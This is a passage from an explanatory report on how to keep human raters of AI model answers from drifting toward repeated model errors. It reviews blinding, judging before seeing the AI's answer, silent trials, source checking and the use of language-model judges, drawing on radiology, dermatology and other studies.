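Attention also declines within a single day. NACCHO's *The Impact of Food Safety Inspectors’ Schedules and Violations*, a summary from an association of US local health officials, describes a Harvard study in which inspectors cited fewer violations at each successive establishment. The researchers attributed this to fatigue and recommended, among other things, limiting inspectors to one or two inspections a day. Raters who switch topics at noon might improve simply because the switch rests them, so a fair test of rotation would give the comparison group equally long breaks.

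### Hiding the source

Blinding withholds information that could sway a rater's judgement, but it can't hide the claim being rated. A blinded rater who reads the tetracycline error every day still becomes familiar with it and might come to accept it.

Hiding the source is easy and prevents a rater's trust in a particular model from affecting the verdict. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), two annotators rated 180 claims using sheets that showed only an item number, the topic and the text, leaving out which model had written each claim and the automatic judges' verdicts. The study did not compare these ratings with unblinded ones, so it shows that the method is practical but not that it improves judgement. Glickman and Sharot's experiment gives better reason to expect a benefit, since people changed their answers twice as often when they thought they were disagreeing with an AI instead of a person.

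Blinding has a drawback, because knowing the source can also make people more careful. In Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis, telling people that a statement came from an unreliable source greatly reduced the effect of repetition. A company could tell raters that every answer comes from a model that makes mistakes, without naming the model.

### Hiding other raters' verdicts

Radiology has much larger studies of this kind of blinding. In English breast cancer screening, two readers examine each woman's X-rays and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the results for 1,119,191 women.

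When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if that decision was visible and 69.8% of the time if it was hidden. When the first reader did not want to recall her, hiding the decision made no difference. The second readers therefore seem to have copied some decisions to recall women, but not decisions against recall. Of the women whom the centres recalled, 22.1% had cancer when the decision was hidden and 20.6% when it was visible. The centres found cancer in almost the same share of all screened women either way.

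Centres that hid decisions may have differed in other ways. Their first readers also recalled fewer women, and hiding those readers' decisions from a later reader could not have directly caused this. But at six centres that used both methods, hiding the decision was again associated with fewer recalls. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which blinded pairs found 83% of cancers and unblinded pairs 76%, though blinding led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. Unlike the English centres, the Dutch programme did not use arbitration to settle disagreements.

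For rating work, these results suggest keeping raters' verdicts independent. If two raters each accept 20% of false claims independently, both accept 4%. If seeing the first rater's acceptance raises the second's chance of accepting to 25%, both accept 5%. Blinding leaves more disagreements to settle, about two per 1,000 women in the English data. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that reporting systems in the UK let the second reader switch blinding off, so rating software should enforce it. Even when blinded, two raters can make the same mistake if both have already read the same recurring error many times.

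### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A rater can commit to a judgement before the software reveals the model's answer or an automatic grader's verdict. This might help, because annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' study chose the same labels as a model far more often when they could see the model's labels.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether it matters when raters see an AI system's verdicts. In their study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of finding in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts together with each image. The other eight recorded their own verdicts before seeing the AI's and could then revise them. When the AI flagged a finding, 71% of the first group's verdicts agreed with it, compared with 65% of the second group's.

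The benefit of judging first depended on whether the AI was right. On findings where radiologists usually agree, those who judged first were correct 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, those who judged first were correct 94% of the time, compared with 96%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that judging first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong on more than a third of the findings. Judging first is therefore a poor general rule for working with an accurate system, but it suits recurring errors, where the model is wrong every time. The study was too small to measure such differences precisely.

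Judging first took no extra time on average, at about 190 seconds per image in both groups. But the radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 verdicts, and only 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Some of their independence may therefore have been reluctance to reconsider a decision they had already made.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians each judge 12 images of skin. Some saw the AI's suggestion first and later reconsidered their answers without it, while others judged alone first and later saw the suggestion. Final accuracy was about the same for both orders.

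The order seemed to matter more for deference, defined as giving no correct answers on the images that the AI got wrong. Seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential participants by 8.4 percentage points among the public, which could be chance, and by 19 points among physicians who read a language model's explanations. However, the AI was wrong on only two or three images per person. Physicians working alone gave the correct disease as their first diagnosis only 11.5% of the time, so many would probably have got those images wrong anyway.

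*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's article about the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, describes the order as almost as important as the person's expertise. The figures in the 2025 version are too uncertain for a claim that strong, but they give some support to Xu and colleagues' recommendation that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

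This order may not prevent drift over many items. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered before they saw the program's answer, and their first answers still moved towards its bias. A rater who chooses a drug before reading the model's answer may already have seen the wrong choice in an answer from the day before. The method also suits short answers better than long ones, because a rater can write down a date or a drug in a few seconds but can't draft a reply to every long question before reading the model's version.

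### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the people doing the work never see the model's output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that this stage has received less attention than model development or formal clinical evaluation. University of Adelaide researchers want international guidelines and would eventually like such trials to be mandatory, according to the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

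In the trial of the kidney model at the Hospital for Sick Children, the method let Kwong and colleagues find a failure without the model influencing patients' care, because clinicians' decisions did not depend on its predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model's score fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on new patients. After the team fixed the problems, it recovered to about 0.91 on a second group.

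A company could use the same design for ratings. One group of raters would answer factual questions using reliable sources, without seeing the model's answers, and software would label the model's answers by comparing them with the raters' answers. The work would not expose these raters to the model's errors, although they might have met the same errors elsewhere. If the company assigned questions at random, it could also compare this group's labels with those of raters who read model output all day, and a growing gap would be a sign of drift.

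Writing an answer takes longer than marking one, so a company would probably use this design for only a small share of its questions. The design also can't measure qualities such as clarity, because a rater has to read the answer to judge them. Everyone in the silent group needs to avoid the model in their other work too. Mandy Rickard, the nurse practitioner who learned to anticipate the kidney model, had been overseeing it.

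### Checking claims against outside sources

A rater who looks a claim up can judge it by evidence instead of familiarity. Looking claims up should reduce false acceptance whatever its cause, including a confident tone, as long as raters do it and the source is right. No known experiment tests whether it prevents the repetition effect, and laboratory researchers usually forbid it. In Hassan and Barber's second experiment, three participants admitted that they had looked up or discussed some of the facts during the week between sessions, but three is far too few to show whether this helps.

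The nearest evidence is mixed. In Shechter and Klauer's experiment, giving participants helpful facts did not clearly reduce the effect of repetition. But participants had to do some reasoning to apply those facts, whereas a rater who looks up tetracycline use in pregnancy can find a direct answer. Crowdworkers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* missed errors, which suggests that telling raters to check is not enough.

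Time is the main obstacle to checking every claim. If a rater reads 200 answers a day and each contains 20 claims, checking them all at two minutes per claim would take 133 hours. Raters have to choose which claims to check, and they are likely to skip the ones that feel familiar. Software could choose for them, partly at random and partly by how often the rater has already seen a claim.

The rating software could also group repeated claims, so that one person checks each claim carefully and later raters see the verdict with a link to the source. The imagined medical rater would then need one sourced note about tetracycline instead of 40 separate decisions. This resembles the corrective feedback that performed well in laboratory studies. But a mistake in a shared note would reach every rater, so a second person should check the notes that appear most often. The software must also distinguish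 a reworded claim from one that differs in an important detail, such as the dose.

### Model judges

A company might avoid drift in human raters' judgement by having a language model do the rating, but repetition sways some models too.

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, gave the same task to 1,000 people and to 1,000 participants simulated with GPT-3, a now-obsolete model. All of them rated statements for truth, interest, sentiment or importance, then rated some of them again, mixed with new ones. GPT-3 kept no memory between requests, so the researchers included its earlier ratings in the second request.

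When people first rated a statement on a quality other than truth, their later rating of its truth rose by 0.26 points on a six-point scale, for statements with middling truth ratings. The rise among the simulated participants was 0.54 points. Neither group showed a reliable rise when the first rating was also of truth. The human result adds to the evidence for having raters judge accuracy first.

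Some newer models behave differently from GPT-3. In the social media simulation by Bouleimen and colleagues, the same post appeared in each of five short news feeds, and the four models then rated it and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher they rated repeated posts than new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
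| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings more than its other ratings, the pattern closest to the human effect. Repetition raised all of Qwen's ratings, importance most. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change reliably, and it rated repeated statements as less interesting. The other posts in the feeds accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the statements did.

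These are small models playing a role, so the results may not apply to a strong current model told to check facts. They suggest that a company should test its own judge by showing it the same false claim several times. Both studies kept the earlier exposures in the text the model read when rating, so a company can avoid this kind of carry-over by starting a new conversation for each answer, though the judge then loses any useful context from earlier ones.

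A new conversation doesn't remove errors the judge learned in training, which may be the same errors it is supposed to catch. Different judges can also make the same mistakes. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that check references, three models from different companies judged whether 132 references were real. Their majority vote was right for 97.5% of the 80 fabricated references but only 32.7% of the 52 real papers. Those papers were found through relabelling, so they were probably harder than average. Even so, adding more judges of this kind would not have corrected the shared tendency to reject real papers. *HALLMARK* concludes that model raters can't replace checks against a database.

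An automatic judge may not measure what people would. In *Beyond Belief*, two annotators compared pairs of texts and chose the one that an ordinary reader would trust more. In 46 pairs, the annotators agreed with each other and an automatic judge had accepted only one of the texts. They chose the accepted text in 29 of those pairs (63%), a result that chance could explain.

### Measures, evidence and gaps

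The table includes accuracy-first rating, warnings and feedback for comparison.

| Measure | Best evidence | Tested against repetition in raters of model output? | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | New restaurant inspectors report 13% to 18% more violations | No | Loses expertise, and the first few exposures matter most |
| Daily limits | Food inspectors cite fewer violations later in the day | No | Less output, and familiar claims stay familiar |
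| Hiding the source | People defer more to answers with an AI label | No, though some studies use it | May remove a reason to be careful |
| Hiding other raters' verdicts | Over a million breast screenings | No | More disagreements, and raters can still share an error |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Small or uncertain effects in X-ray and skin diagnosis | No | Impractical for long answers, and first judgements can drift |
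| Silent trials | A hospital trial that exposed a failing model | No | Slow, and unsuitable for judging style |
| Checking against sources | No direct test of the repetition effect | No | Too slow for every claim |
| Accuracy-first rating | Laboratory studies and one with content moderators | No | Protection may fade within a week if the rater lacks the relevant knowledge |
| Warnings about AI errors | Fewer inherited errors in an invented diagnosis task | No | Unknown effect after months of work |
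| Feedback on wrong verdicts | Large effects in a few laboratory studies | No | Needs reliable answers and a separate set of test items |
| Model judges | Four small models with four different patterns | Does not apply, because no human rates | May share the errors of the model under test |
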